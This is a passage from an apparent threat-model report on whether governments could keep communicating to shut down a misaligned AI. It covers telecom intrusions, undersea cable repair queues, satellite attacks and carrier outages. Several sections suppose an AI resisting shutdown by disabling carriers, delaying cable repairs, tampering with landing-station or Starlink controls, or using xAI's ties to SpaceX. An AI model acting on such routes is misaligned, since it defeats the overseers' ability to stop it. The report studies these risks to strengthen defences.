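| A few edge routers | Traffic that passes through them | Local, until engineers replace or disconnect them |
| An account for most of the routers | Traffic across the network | Most of the network, until engineers restore the settings |
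| The servers that run the core | Subscriber data, locations and texts | The whole carrier, for days if the backups are gone too |

Salt Typhoon's account with access to 100,000 routers was probably enough to cause a serious outage. Keeping the network down is harder, because an attacker would have to find the backups, the out-of-band access and the accounts that engineers would use for repairs, then disable them all at about the same time. A spy doesn't need to do this and may avoid looking for these things, because every extra login risks discovery. The Kyivstar intruders spent more than six months inside the network before they attacked. Salt Typhoon had access for years, but no public evidence shows that the group prepared to destroy anything, and American officials thought it was mainly gathering intelligence. They accuse a different Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, of entering infrastructure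 to disrupt it during a conflict.

Destroying a carrier's systems also has disadvantages for the attacker. After wiping Kyivstar's systems, the intruders could no longer listen to its customers, and every other carrier in Ukraine had reason to check its own systems.

### Holding many carriers at once

Salt Typhoon was inside at least eight or nine large carriers during the same period, even though carriers buy routers from several manufacturers. Many carriers use the same few brands, and many have unpatched flaws and weak passwords. Cisco's researchers found that the group had kept access to equipment from more than one vendor.

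Newer equipment may help protect carriers. Simon told Bloomberg in 2024 that T-Mobile was less exposed because its traffic could stay on 5G equipment, whereas most companies rarely refresh their 2G equipment (Insurance Journal, 2024). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but attackers did get into other carriers partly through old, unpatched routers. If a carrier's equipment is all alike, though, a single flaw could affect the whole network.

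Shared suppliers are the more worrying route, because an intruder who could alter a supplier's software before it reached the carriers would not have to break into each one separately. In 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson software accidentally cut off mobile data for O2's customers in Britain and SoftBank's in Japan on the same day. An AI agent that a supplier used to maintain several carriers' networks would already have access to those networks.

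Wiping many carriers' systems at once would still take more work than spying on them. Each carrier has its own accounts, backups and server layout, and a human team would need months to prepare for each. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself might prepare for many carriers in parallel, but it would also run a greater risk of discovery, because one careless copy could alert the other carriers. T-Mobile, for example, shared what it learned about the intruders' methods with federal agencies and other carriers.

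If an attack on several carriers succeeded, repairs would probably take longer than they did at Kyivstar, because the carriers would all need help from the same few equipment makers. Those companies' engineers might have to travel to each site if they couldn't use their remote connections.

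## Undersea cables and the capacity to repair them

Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the data that passes between continents, including nearly all long-distance phone calls, according to *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025), an industry study of the repair fleet. Governments and armed forces use them too. Most breaks cause little trouble because traffic can move to other cables. To cut people off, an attacker would have to break several cables at once or choose a place that has only one or two. Repairing a cable usually takes longer than the eight days Kyivstar needed to restore its services after intruders wiped its servers, because it requires a ship.

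### How cables fail

A modern cable is about as thick as a garden hose and contains glass fibres wrapped in insulation and steel. Light fades over long distances, so long cables have amplifiers along the seabed, called repeaters, which equipment on shore powers through the cable. Severing the fibres stops traffic. Damage to the insulation alone lets electricity leak into the sea, which engineers call a shunt fault. About half of all faults are shunt faults. Because the fibres are intact, the cable can often keep carrying traffic until a repair ship is free, unless the repeaters lose too much power.

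In October 2026 the world had 607 working cable systems totalling about 1.5 million kilometres, according to CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership*. Estimates of faults range from 150 to 200 a year. Repairs have averaged 200 a year since 2015, even though the total length of cable grew by half. Operators bury cables deeper and choose safer routes, which is probably part of the reason repairs haven't increased in proportion. Fishing boats and dragged anchors cause two-thirds of faults, according to TeleGeography's *You've Read a Lot on Cable Breaks Lately*, and nearly all faults happen in shallow or busy water near the shore.

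A few places have far more cable damage than others. Two cables connect Taiwan to the Matsu Islands, which lie just off the Chinese coast in a strait that averages 70 metres deep. Ships and fishing gear cut them 27 times between 2018 and 2022, and there were four more major outages by 2025. In the Baltic, CircleID counts 11 disruptions since 2023 to undersea infrastructure, including power cables and gas pipelines. An anchor does the same damage whether the crew dropped it deliberately or by accident, so these counts alone don't establish sabotage, though they lead people to suspect it.

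### Where the traffic goes

Traffic can be rerouted around a break only if other cables have spare capacity, so most large users spread their traffic over several cables in advance. *The Role of Governments in Subsea Cable Repair* (2026), from the CCRC, an Australian government centre, points out that competing cable owners depend on each other for this capacity.

The Australia–Singapore Cable, which runs 4,600 kilometres from Perth, broke in Indonesian waters on 4 September 2026. Its owner, Vocus, moved the traffic to cables on the other side of Australia that reach Asia by way of Japan, the United States and Hong Kong. Vocus then set up an extra 100-gigabit-per-second path between Japan and Guam so that less traffic had to take the longest routes (Mok, 2026, *Major Cable Breaks Between Perth and Singapore Reported in Indonesian Waters*).

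Rerouted traffic takes longer to arrive and crowds the cables that still work. In November 2026, cable faults slowed the internet significantly in Pakistan, according to *Pakistan internet problems related to subsea cable faults, telecoms authority says* (Combs, 2026). But a slow internet hinders organising less than one might expect. A phone call needs roughly 100 kilobits per second, so the path from Japan to Guam could in principle carry a million calls at once. If a country loses most of its capacity, its carriers can protect calls and messages by restricting video.

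### From the fault to the splice

The cable's operators first locate the damage. They can send pulses of light down a fibre and time the reflection from the break, or take electrical measurements from the shore. They then call the company that maintains the cable, which keeps ships on standby and spare cable in depots. A ship is typically ready to sail within 24 hours, and the voyage takes seven or eight days on average but can take two weeks. If the fault is in a country's territorial waters or economic zone, the owner may also need a permit before work can start.

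At the site, the crew usually drags a hook along the seabed to catch the cable, then lifts one end aboard and tests the cable between there and the shore. The crew then attaches that end to a buoy while fetching the other. The two ends no longer reach each other at the surface, so the crew splices in a length of spare cable, joining the fibres one by one, and lowers the repaired section. Bad weather can interrupt any of this. Customers may still have to wait after the splice, because each internet provider has to reconfigure its own equipment before service returns, according to *Service Outage*, a repair log by the cable operator Quintillion.

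An ordinary cable repair in 2026 took 18 days. On 29 October, a fault disrupted the West Africa Cable System between the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Republic of Congo. Congo Telecom kept its customers connected over other links. The cable returned to service on 16 November, two days ahead of schedule, according to Telecompaper's *WACS subsea cable completes repairs after 29 October disruptioin*.

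### Why counts of repair ships differ

The most widely quoted number of repair ships is 22. Nikolich and Gallo take it from a US government document, *Reply Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2025), which cites a 2024 article in The Verge. All three sources therefore give the same count, not independent ones.

Constable and colleagues count 62 ships that lay or repair telecommunications cables, leaving out Russian ships and shallow-water barges. By their count, 26 only lay cable, 19 are under contract for repairs and 16 do both, which adds up to 61. But their list of ships has 22 for maintenance, 12 for both jobs and 28 for laying cable. The figure of 22 therefore seems to cover ships whose main job is repair, while about 34 do repairs at least some of the time. In an emergency, some of the others could probably help if their owners were willing to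 interrupt a construction contract.

Cable owners pay for the repair fleet through annual fees, often shared according to the length of cable each has in a region. This arrangement makes sense for repairing accidental damage, but it gives owners little reason to pay for ships that would be idle except in a war. The fleet is also old. By 2040, 15 maintenance ships will need replacing, and Asia may need five additional ships.

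### How long the queue would take

Suppose *n* cables break at the same time, *s* ships are available and each repair occupies a ship for *d* days. Clearing the queue then takes about

n × d / s days.

Constable and colleagues' forecast for 2025 implies a worldwide *d* of about 16 days per repair, including the voyage, though they do not give the figure themselves. They expected 212 repairs to need the equivalent of 16 ships working 210 days each, or 3,360 ship-days.

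In a normal year, 200 faults need 3,200 ship-days of work. If 22 ships can each work 350 days, they can provide 7,700 ship-days, so on an average day about nine are busy and 13 are free. The faults also occur one or two at a time. The table compares this with hypothetical cases in which many cables break at once.

| Case | Breaks | Ships | Days to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary break | 1 | 1 | 16 |
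| Worldwide attack, every ship that does repairs | 60 | 34 | 28 |
| Worldwide attack, dedicated repair ships only | 60 | 22 | 44 |
| Worldwide attack, nine of those ships busy with ordinary faults | 60 | 13 | 74 |
| Attack on one region | 12 | 3 | 64 |
| The same, but one ship refuses to sail | 12 | 2 | 96 |

The formula is approximate because ships complete whole repairs, not fractions of them. Some users would also regain service before all the repairs were finished. With 60 breaks and 22 ships, the first 22 cables would be back after about 16 days, and owners would presumably start with the most important ones.

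An attacker could spread the damage over time. Nikolich and Gallo observe that an adversary only has to break cables faster than they can be repaired. On the numbers above, 22 ships can repair about ten cables a week, and ordinary faults use up four of those repairs. To make the worldwide backlog keep growing, an attacker would have to break about six cables a week and sustain that rate while navies searched for the culprit.

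A single region could reach that point much sooner. Just over half of all faults happen in and around Southeast Asia, where repair ships are often busy 80–90% of the time. Five ships that are each busy 85% of the time have less spare time combined than one idle ship, so they would need 107 days to repair five extra breaks unless they put off other repairs. The study's fleet forecast uses a target of 60% busy time to prevent such backlogs.

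### What the formula leaves out

Permits often cause more delay than the repair. Testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) put the average wait before a repair begins at a month and a half worldwide, much of it spent getting permission to work in foreign waters. If all the owners in the 44-day case applied at once and each waited that long, clearing the queue would take about 90 days. India may require a financial bond before it issues a permit, and Indonesia restricts foreign ships, but governments can waive such rules in an emergency. *When cable faults raise security concerns* (2026), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, recommends that countries agree in advance how to request and approve help.

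Ships also need trained crews, compatible spare cable, and insurance, which may be hard to get in a war zone. CCRC warns that an extreme natural disaster can cause several faults at once, and that severe storms can leave crews less time to fix them.

Repair capacity also depends on who owns the ships. Repairs in part of the Pacific go through an agreement called the Yokohama Zone, which relies on three operators. A Chinese state-owned company holds the controlling interest in one of them, S.B. Submarine Systems of Shanghai, which has repaired cables for Google and Meta. Nikolich and Gallo note that in a conflict over Taiwan, China could slow American repairs without sabotage by keeping its ships in port. The United States has had no government repair ship since the Navy deactivated the *Zeus* in 2025, and only two of the 22 ships in NTIA's count fly the American flag.

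The European Commission similarly concluded in 2025 that existing ships repaired ordinary cable damage in EU waters reasonably fast but were too few to respond in time to simultaneous attacks in several seas.

### Tonga and Vietnam

On 15 January 2022, a volcanic eruption in Tonga caused an underwater landslide that broke the country's only international cable. For the first few days, outsiders could learn very little about what had happened, and Australia and New Zealand sent surveillance aircraft to look. The main island was without its cable for five weeks. The landslide also broke the domestic cable linking the main island to others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Undersea Telecommunication Cables*, people and businesses on the outer islands still lacked service long after the main island had it back. Full repair took almost 18 months.

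Vietnam stayed online in February 2023 when five of its international cables had faults at about the same time, which cut its undersea capacity by about 75% according to ASPI. The remaining quarter presumably came from sections that the faults had not affected. Full restoration took nine months.

One ship working continuously could have repaired five cables in 80 days, according to the formula. Vietnam's repairs took nine months, which suggests that the ships spent much of that time waiting for permission or working elsewhere. Repair time is also a poor measure of an outage's effect on people. Tonga's five weeks without its cable cut people off far more than Vietnam's nine months of reduced capacity.

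### Damage and suspicion in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 several cables failed in the Red Sea near Jeddah, slowing connections in Pakistan, India and the Gulf. Microsoft warned users of its Azure cloud service to expect delays on traffic through the Middle East and rerouted it. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, thought a commercial ship had probably damaged the cables by dragging its anchor. Losing cables in the Red Sea is a problem because many of the links between Europe and Asia run through it. Repairs took months after three cables failed there in February 2024, when owners had to get permits from Yemen's government while Houthi forces were attacking ships.

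Two cables belonging to the Australian company Subco developed shunt faults off Perth on the same day in August 2026. Subco's chief executive said the faults came one straight after the other and close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two undersea cables reportedly damaged off the coast of Perth*. The company had also noticed a vessel behaving suspiciously nearby. The link from Perth to Singapore went down, and the Australian Federal Police began assessing a report about the faults, according to iTnews' *AFP assessing report in connection with Perth cable faults*.

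None of this proves sabotage. *Major Underwater Internet Cable Damage In Australia Raises Suspicions Of Targeted Attacks* (Greenbaum, 2026) quotes David Brewster of the Australian National University, who named Russia and China as the most likely suspects but did not know whether the damage was deliberate. Australia stayed connected because it has about 16 international cables. Less than a month later, the Australia–Singapore Cable broke, so two routes between Perth and Singapore had faults in quick succession. In the same week as the Subco faults, *Submarine cables in Australia, Indo-Pacific face growing attack risk* (Pearlman, 2026) reported a call for better monitoring and repair capacity.

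The clearest evidence of hostile preparation comes from the Arctic. In spring 2026 Britain, Norway and the United States tracked and disrupted a covert exercise off Norway in which Russian deep-sea submersibles practised placing a weapon designed to disable the two cables that connect Svalbard to the mainland. The submersibles cut no cables. Nikolich and Gallo point out that Svalbard has a ground station that receives satellite data for Europe, the United States and Japan, so an attack there would affect more than the islanders. The incident also shows that a navy can sometimes catch such an operation in time, at least when it is already watching the area.

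### What an AI could do without a ship

To disable an undersea cable, an AI with no ships or human helpers would have to take over somebody else's vessel or attack the equipment at the ends of the cable. This equipment, housed in landing stations and data centres, supplies power to the repeaters and produces the light that carries the traffic. Operators commonly use management systems to monitor and adjust it from a distant control room, and an intruder in those systems could stop traffic on a cable within minutes.

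The effect would probably not last as long as that of a break, because staff at the landing station could restore the old settings within hours or days. No intruder is publicly known to have permanently damaged the underwater parts of a cable by remote command. Many cables also have several owners who run their own equipment on separate fibres, so one stolen login might affect only some of the traffic. The danger would be greater if many cables used the same management software, or if one technology company controlled enough of the fibres on a route.

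In April 2022 American federal agents in Honolulu said they had stopped a break-in of this kind at a company whose servers helped run an undersea cable serving Hawaii. The company lost no service. In August 2025 the FCC (2025) adopted cybersecurity and physical security requirements for cable licences. It has also considered a faster review for applicants that avoid, among other things, hardware and software from foreign adversaries and repair ships that those countries operate.

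An AI might achieve more by delaying repairs to accidental damage than by damaging cables itself. Cables fail several times a week worldwide, and repairs depend on emails, permits, route records and bookings. Interference with any of these could keep a ship in port or send it to the wrong place. International cybersecurity rules that took effect for new ships in 2025 don't apply to older ones, and about 80% of cable ships entered service more than two decades ago. Constable and colleagues found no government rules aimed specifically at the repair fleet. People could work around some of the interference by telephone, and an experienced crew can splice a cable without an office computer, so interference would more easily lengthen an outage than make it permanent.

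### Islands and well-connected countries

How much a cable attack could hamper a coordinated response depends mainly on how many other routes a country has.

| Place | Cables affected | What people lost | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga, 2022 | Its only international cable, and a domestic one | All cable links abroad | Five weeks, and almost 18 months for the domestic cable |
| Vietnam, 2023 | Five | About 75% of undersea capacity | Nine months |
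| Western Australia, September 2026 | One | A direct route to Singapore | More than 12 days |
| The Congos, October 2026 | One | Little, thanks to other links | 18 days |

In an island state like Tonga, one cable break can cut ministers off from allies, foreign engineers and their own citizens abroad for weeks. The ministers may still be able to phone each other, because a local call doesn't need the international cable as long as the carrier's core network is on the same island. But they could lose services that rely on servers abroad. If a foreign cloud company hosts the government's email, for example, even two offices on the same street could be unable to email each other.

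Britain, Japan or the United States would be much harder to isolate. An attacker would have to break dozens of cables that come ashore in different places, and cables through the Channel Tunnel would still connect Britain to the continent. Satellites could also carry some urgent calls, though far less than the cables' full traffic. A cabinet with 12 hours to spare would mostly use domestic lines, so cutting the undersea cables would be a poor way to stop it from meeting.

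The attack would matter more if the response had to cross an ocean. Breaking a few cables would probably still leave enough capacity to send the shutdown order to most of the forty sites in the earlier example. But a site in a place served by only one or two cables might miss the order, and the AI could spread again from there.

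## Satellites as a target and as a fallback

A satellite link could carry a shutdown order to a data centre that had lost its only cable, if someone there had the equipment to receive it. But satellite networks can fail too, and in the best-documented cases the failure started on the ground.

### The parts of a satellite network

A user's terminal, usually a small dish with a modem, exchanges radio signals with a satellite. The satellite generally relays them to a ground station, which is connected by cable to the operator's network and the rest of the internet. A management network of computers commands the satellites, allocates capacity and updates the terminals.

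A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up and stays above the same point on the equator, so a single satellite can serve most of a continent. Starlink, the network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has satellites at about 550 kilometres. Each one passes out of a user's view within minutes, so Starlink needs thousands of them and must keep handing users from one to the next.

Attackers have good reasons to target ground equipment rather than satellites. Destroying a satellite takes a missile or another spacecraft, and the debris can hit the attacker's own satellites. Lin, Abney and colleagues (2024), in *Outer Space Cyberattacks*, think these drawbacks push rational states towards hacking. Ground computers run fairly ordinary software, and staff log in to them remotely. User terminals are even easier to reach because they are in homes and vehicles, where soldiers can jam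 them and police can confiscate them.

### The attack on Viasat

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used KA-SAT, a geostationary satellite owned by the American company Viasat. A subsidiary of the European operator Eutelsat still ran the ground network for Viasat, which had only recently bought the business. The United States and European governments later blamed Russia for the attack.

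According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, hackers had started trying to log in to a management centre in Turin at 5 p.m. local time the previous day, through a VPN that administrators used. After several failures they got in and found servers that showed how many modems were online. A few hours later they reached the server that sent modems their software updates.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the first visible trouble came at 03:02 UTC, when modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, making it hard for other modems to stay connected. Staff forced the offending modems offline, but others took their place. At about 04:15, modems across much of Europe started dropping out in large numbers, and within 45 minutes tens of thousands had disconnected. They did not try to reconnect, because the hackers had used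 the management network to overwrite data in the modems' memory.

Viasat initially described these as legitimate management commands and said it had no evidence of tampering with the modems' software. In *AcidRain*, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen found that explanation incomplete. They had analysed a program that erases a modem's storage and restarts it. It had been uploaded from Italy to a malware database on 15 March, and they suggested that the hackers had sent it out through the management system. Viasat then confirmed that a legitimate command had run the program.

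In 2022 Viasat blamed a misconfiguration for letting the hackers through the VPN, but its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said in 2023 that the company still didn't know how they had first got in. He ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown flaw, and said Viasat had considered whether an insider helped.

The attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline, including most of those active in Ukraine, on a network with more than 100,000 customers. In Germany, 5,800 Enercon wind turbines lost remote monitoring and control, though Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen point out that the turbines themselves still worked. Colaluca said Viasat hadn't known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

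Viasat had the network largely stable within hours and fully stable within days, but restoring users' modems took longer. Some recovered after an update sent by satellite, and a factory reset could have restored the rest, but Viasat decided that replacing them was quicker. It had shipped nearly 30,000 by 30 March, five weeks after the attack, and was still sending more. The company sold through distributors, so it often had no direct contact with the people whose modems had failed. Further attacks also hindered the recovery. DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT* (2023), the summary of a talk about the response, describes several network attacks that seemed designed to keep users offline.

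The responders also had trouble with communication. Foreign security services that Colaluca had never dealt with were asking for hourly updates, so the US National Security Agency took over contact with governments while Viasat dealt with its customers.

### How much it hurt Ukraine's army

American and European officials say the hackers meant to disrupt the Ukrainian government's and military's communications. How far they succeeded is disputed. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a March 2022 Reuters report whose headline included a remark by Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, about a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. In September 2022 Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood the remark. He said the army had mainly used landlines, with satellite links as a backup.

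Both statements are hard to check, and a government at war has reasons to play down its losses. Viasat says that the government users it managed directly were unaffected, but a Ukrainian unit could have been using an ordinary modem bought through a distributor. Colaluca also said the hackers had targeted particular regions and groups of customers. Ukraine's commanders clearly kept enough communications to organise the defence of Kyiv. The most likely explanation is that the landlines held and the commanders lost a backup on the morning they were most likely to need it.

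### Starlink in Ukraine

Two days after the attack, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Musk for Starlink terminals. The country received more than 50,000 over the next three years, according to *Extending the Battlespace to Space*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. The terminals connected hospitals, schools and scattered army units. Russia repeatedly tried to jam them, and SpaceX responded with software updates so fast that an American defence official called them "eyewatering".

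Ukraine's dependence on one supplier caused problems in October 2026, when new restrictions, introduced without warning, disconnected Starshield terminals that travelled too fast. Starshield is the military version of Starlink, and Ukrainian forces mount its terminals on vehicles and drones. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that troops cancelled combat missions and had difficulty with logistics and reconnaissance. Dysa (2026), in *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal, Musk says Kyiv violated terms*, gives the limit as 160 kilometres an hour. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the limit prevented Ukraine from intercepting some of Russia's jet-powered attack drones. After more than a week, terminals again worked at over 400 kilometres an hour.

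Nobody has accepted responsibility. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributes the decision to Musk, as does a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Yildirim (2026) in *Musk Claims Ukraine Violated Starlink Terms of Service*. Reuters traced the order to the White House. Musk and American officials each said that only the other could have made the decision. All these accounts rely on anonymous sources, so it remains unclear who made it. A request from Washington would not have been unusual. Six former officials told Reuters that the Biden and Trump administrations had several times asked SpaceX to turn Starlink on or off in particular countries, including turning it off to stop militias in Yemen and Lebanon from using it, according to The Straits Times' *US has for years asked Musk to alter Starlink service in Ukraine* (2026).

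A terminal also had to be on a special list to work while moving, according to Serhii Sternenko, a former Ukrainian adviser. An intruder who could edit such a list, or change the speed limit, could disconnect a government's vehicles without affecting anyone else's service. The government might need time to establish that this was an attack and not a policy, since outsiders still don't know who gave the order in October.

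### Jamming and raids in Iran

When Iran's government cut off the internet in January 2026, Starlink was one of the few ways left to get online. The government tried to block it by jamming the satellites' signals with radio noise. Euronews (2026) reports that users in parts of Tehran lost up to 40% of their data packets. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* traces a higher figure of 80% to anonymous users' reports passed on by a digital rights activist, so it may describe only the worst-affected places.

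The authorities also broadcast false GPS signals, which can disrupt a terminal because it uses its position to find satellites. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) describes data from one terminal that detected the false signals, switched on countermeasures and still lost 20% of its packets during 24 minutes of use. This is direct evidence of the method, but one terminal is too small a sample to show much about the rest of the country.

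Packet loss on this scale ruins a video call but doesn't necessarily stop a text message, because the sender's device can resend it. If the link loses 40% of packets at random, the chance that one packet fails five times in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. At 80% loss, five attempts all fail about a third of the time, and it takes about 20 attempts to reduce the failure rate to 1%. Jamming often comes in bursts, so users might have to wait for a gap.

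Finding the terminals may have been more effective than jamming them. A terminal's radio signals give away its position. Supercluster describes people hiding terminals on rooftops and sharing them with neighbours, while the authorities flew drones over houses to find them. Iranian law punishes possession with six months to two years in prison, and importing more than ten devices with up to ten years. In January, police reportedly arrested fourteen young protesters who had gathered at a villa outside Tehran to get online. Prinsloo and Newman (2026), in *Iran's Crackdown on Starlink Sellers Hits Rare Link to Internet*, later reported that 46 people had been arrested and 139 devices seized. Iran had admitted to an ITU panel in November 2025 that it was struggling to locate and disable the terminals by itself. A misaligned AI with no police force would find it harder still, unless it could obtain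 the satellite operator's records of terminal locations.

### Two and a half hours without Starlink

On 24 July 2025 Starlink went down worldwide at about 19:13 UTC for around two and a half hours. Madory thought it was probably the longest outage since Starlink became a major service.

*Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, explains how the company's engineers narrowed down the cause. Every region lost service at once. If some satellites had broken, service would have worsened and recovered in different regions as they passed overhead, since each satellite circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes. Some terminals could not find a satellite, while others connected to the ground station but got no further. These symptoms pointed to the central software that assigns terminals to satellites and routes their traffic. SpaceX confirmed that software running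 its core network had failed, and reportedly told resellers that an upgrade to computers on the ground had gone wrong.

Starlink has thousands of satellites and can withstand the loss of a few, but that did not protect it from a fault in the software they all relied on. As with the DNS failures, the repair was probably quicker because no intruder had locked the engineers out.

### What satellites could carry

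Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026, up from 4.4 million at the end of 2024, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that Starlink has more than 9,600 satellites and serves customers in 164 countries.

Starlink's capacity is still small compared with that of cables. SpaceX designed its next satellites, the V3, to provide 1 terabit per second (Tbps) of download capacity each, and planned to start launching them in the second half of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Ready to Go Public in Massive IPO*. PitchBook's *SpaceX Initiation Report* (2026) puts this at ten times the capacity of the current V2 Mini, which would therefore have about 0.1 Tbps. Google's Dunant cable between Virginia and France was designed for 250 Tbps, as much as the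 full capacity of about 2,500 current satellites.

At any given moment, most of the fleet is also too far away to serve a particular country. If 9,600 satellites were spread evenly around the world, four or five would be above a country the size of Britain. Satellites over nearby seas can help, so suppose that 20 could serve the country, with 2 Tbps between them. The table compares that capacity with some possible uses, allowing 100 kilobits per second for a phone call and 3 megabits per second for a home in the evening. The numbers of users are invented.

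| Use | Capacity needed | Share of 2 Tbps |
|---|---|---|
| A 1,000-character order to 100,000 people within a minute | 0.013 gigabits per second | Under 0.001% |
| 10,000 officials and engineers on the phone at once | 1 gigabit per second | 0.05% |
| 100,000 emergency calls at once | 10 gigabits per second | 0.5% |
| Ordinary evening use in 30 million homes | 90 Tbps | 45 times the total |

Satellites could therefore easily carry command messages and emergency calls, but not a country's ordinary traffic. This would be true even if the estimate of 20 satellites were several times too low. But the operator would have to prioritize urgent traffic, because a few hundred thousand people watching video could use up the 2 Tbps.

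The number of terminals may be a tighter limit than capacity. Most people who need to call an ambulance don't have a dish. Starlink's direct-to-phone service could help them because the satellite acts as a distant mast that an ordinary phone can reach. PitchBook counts 651 satellites with this ability and 27 partner carriers, and Broadband Breakfast reports that 7.4 million devices use the service each month. The service is much slower than a dish, and the phone usually connects as a customer of the partner carrier. If intruders had deleted that carrier's subscriber database, the phone might not be able to connect through either a satellite or a working mast.

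### Separate routes and shared faults

How much a satellite link helps as a fallback depends on whether it fails independently of other links. Suppose an attack would cut a ministry's ground lines in 1 crisis out of 100 and its satellite link in 1 out of 20. If the two failures were unrelated, the ministry would lose both in only 1 crisis out of 2,000. But suppose the same supplier maintains both, so that one intrusion could disable them together, and that this happens in 1 crisis out of 200. The ministry would then be ten times as likely to lose both links to a single intrusion as to two unrelated failures, and buying a more reliable dish would hardly help.

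Starlink's traffic has to pass through its own ground network to reach other networks, so a satellite user still can't open a website whose DNS records or cloud provider have failed. Control of the company is also concentrated, since Musk's shares let him elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its filing to sell shares to the public. SpaceX has merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, so a misaligned AI developed there might start with unusually close access to the network that its opponents would fall back on. This is speculative and depends heavily on how far the two businesses share systems.

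On balance, satellites make a coordinated response harder to stop, as long as the people involved keep their other links. A cabinet with 12 hours to spare could have waited out the Starlink outage of July 2025, and an attacker who had disabled its carriers would need a second successful intrusion to disable its satellite phones. The advantage shrinks if every ministry, carrier and data centre picks Starlink as its only backup, because a single intrusion could then disable all the backups. ThousandEyes recommends combining satellites with fibre or mobile links that don't depend on the same control software. A terminal from a second satellite company would help for the same reason, but somebody has to set it up and test it beforehand, since activating a new account may require the internet connection that has failed.

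## What nationwide carrier outages have shown

A backup link matters most when a carrier's network fails nationwide, as several have by accident since 2022. Regulators and official reviewers investigated most of these outages, and their reports are the best public record of what people lose when a carrier is down for half a day and how its engineers restore service.

### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's big three carriers, ran its mobile, landline and home internet services over a single core network. In July 2022 it was in the sixth of seven stages of upgrading that core. Its risk-scoring program had first rated the upgrade as high-risk, then lowered the rating because the earlier stages had gone well, so the next change did not require laboratory testing. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator,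 the CRTC, describes the outage that followed.

At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, Rogers staff deleted a filter while tidying up the settings of some routers. The filter had kept the internet's full list of BGP routes out of the separate system that Rogers' routers used to share routes among themselves. Without it, the list flooded into the core routers, which crashed within minutes because they had no limit on how much routing data they would accept. More than 12 million customers lost service.

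The engineers could not see what had gone wrong. Their management network ran over the core that had just crashed, much as Facebook's repair tools had depended on its own failed DNS, and their operations centre had no link from another carrier. Rogers had to send people to the routers. Its staff also relied on Rogers phones, so the company sent competitors' SIM cards to its remote sites so that staff could talk to each other. Engineers had made several changes that night and, without the error logs, didn't know which one to undo. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. They then let phones back on gradually to avoid overloading the network again, and the outage lasted about 26 hours.

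Rogers was also slow to notify others. At 6 a.m. its chief technology officer told his counterparts at Bell and TELUS, the other two big carriers, about the outage and warned them of possible cyberattacks. Rogers did not notify the companies that deliver 9-1-1 calls until 8:39, or the CRTC until 11:19. Pelmorex, which distributes Canada's emergency alerts, learned of the outage from the news.

The outage disrupted Interac, which handles electronic payments and bank transfers for much of Canada, and affected hospitals, energy and transport companies and all three levels of government. A large share of Rogers customers could not reach 9-1-1, though the published review withholds the number of failed calls. Emergency alerts could not reach Rogers phones or most of the company's television and radio stations.

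### Optus, November 2023 and September 2025

Optus, Australia's second-largest carrier, has had two serious failures. On 8 November 2023 it lost service nationwide after a change that its routers could not handle. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet, says the outage lasted 16 hours and left 2,500 people unable to reach emergency services, though these figures are best treated as rough. The government ordered a review by Richard Bean, a former deputy head of the communications regulator, and accepted all 18 of his recommendations. ABC News' *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024) reported that carriers would have to share details of outages as they happened and that a new "custodian" would oversee Triple Zero, the emergency number. Optus said it had reconfigured its routers.

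The second failure, on 18 September 2025, was smaller but did more known harm. Just after midnight, Optus and its contractor Nokia began upgrading a firewall. According to RNZ (2025), Optus gave Nokia the wrong instructions and Nokia chose the wrong method, so the upgrade shut down equipment without redirecting the calls that used it. Ordinary calls took another path, but many Triple Zero calls did not. The failure lasted almost 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales.

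Because most calls still worked, Optus took about 13 hours to notice the triple-0 failure. An independent review by Kerry Schott found that staff had barely looked at the early alerts, Newell reports in *Optus triple-0 failure*. Optus then told the government that the problem was over and had affected up to ten calls. The communications department learned the full scale only the next afternoon, according to DITRDCSA's *Opening Statement* to a parliamentary committee.

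According to that statement, more than 600 emergency calls failed. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that the Schott review found about 75% of more than 600 calls failed, or roughly 450 or a little more. The department may have counted every attempt. The number of deaths is also uncertain. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, the department's statement gives three, and Newell gives two. It is hard to know whether an ambulance would have saved any particular person, but of the outages described here, this one is the most clearly associated with deaths.

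### AT&T in 2024 and Verizon in 2026

At 2:42 a.m. Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee connected a misconfigured piece of equipment to the carrier's mobile network. No colleague had checked the settings, although AT&T's rules required it. Three minutes later the network went into "protect mode", a safety feature that stops a fault from spreading, and disconnected every device. The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) counts more than 125 million devices cut off, 92 million blocked voice calls and 25,000 failed calls to 911.

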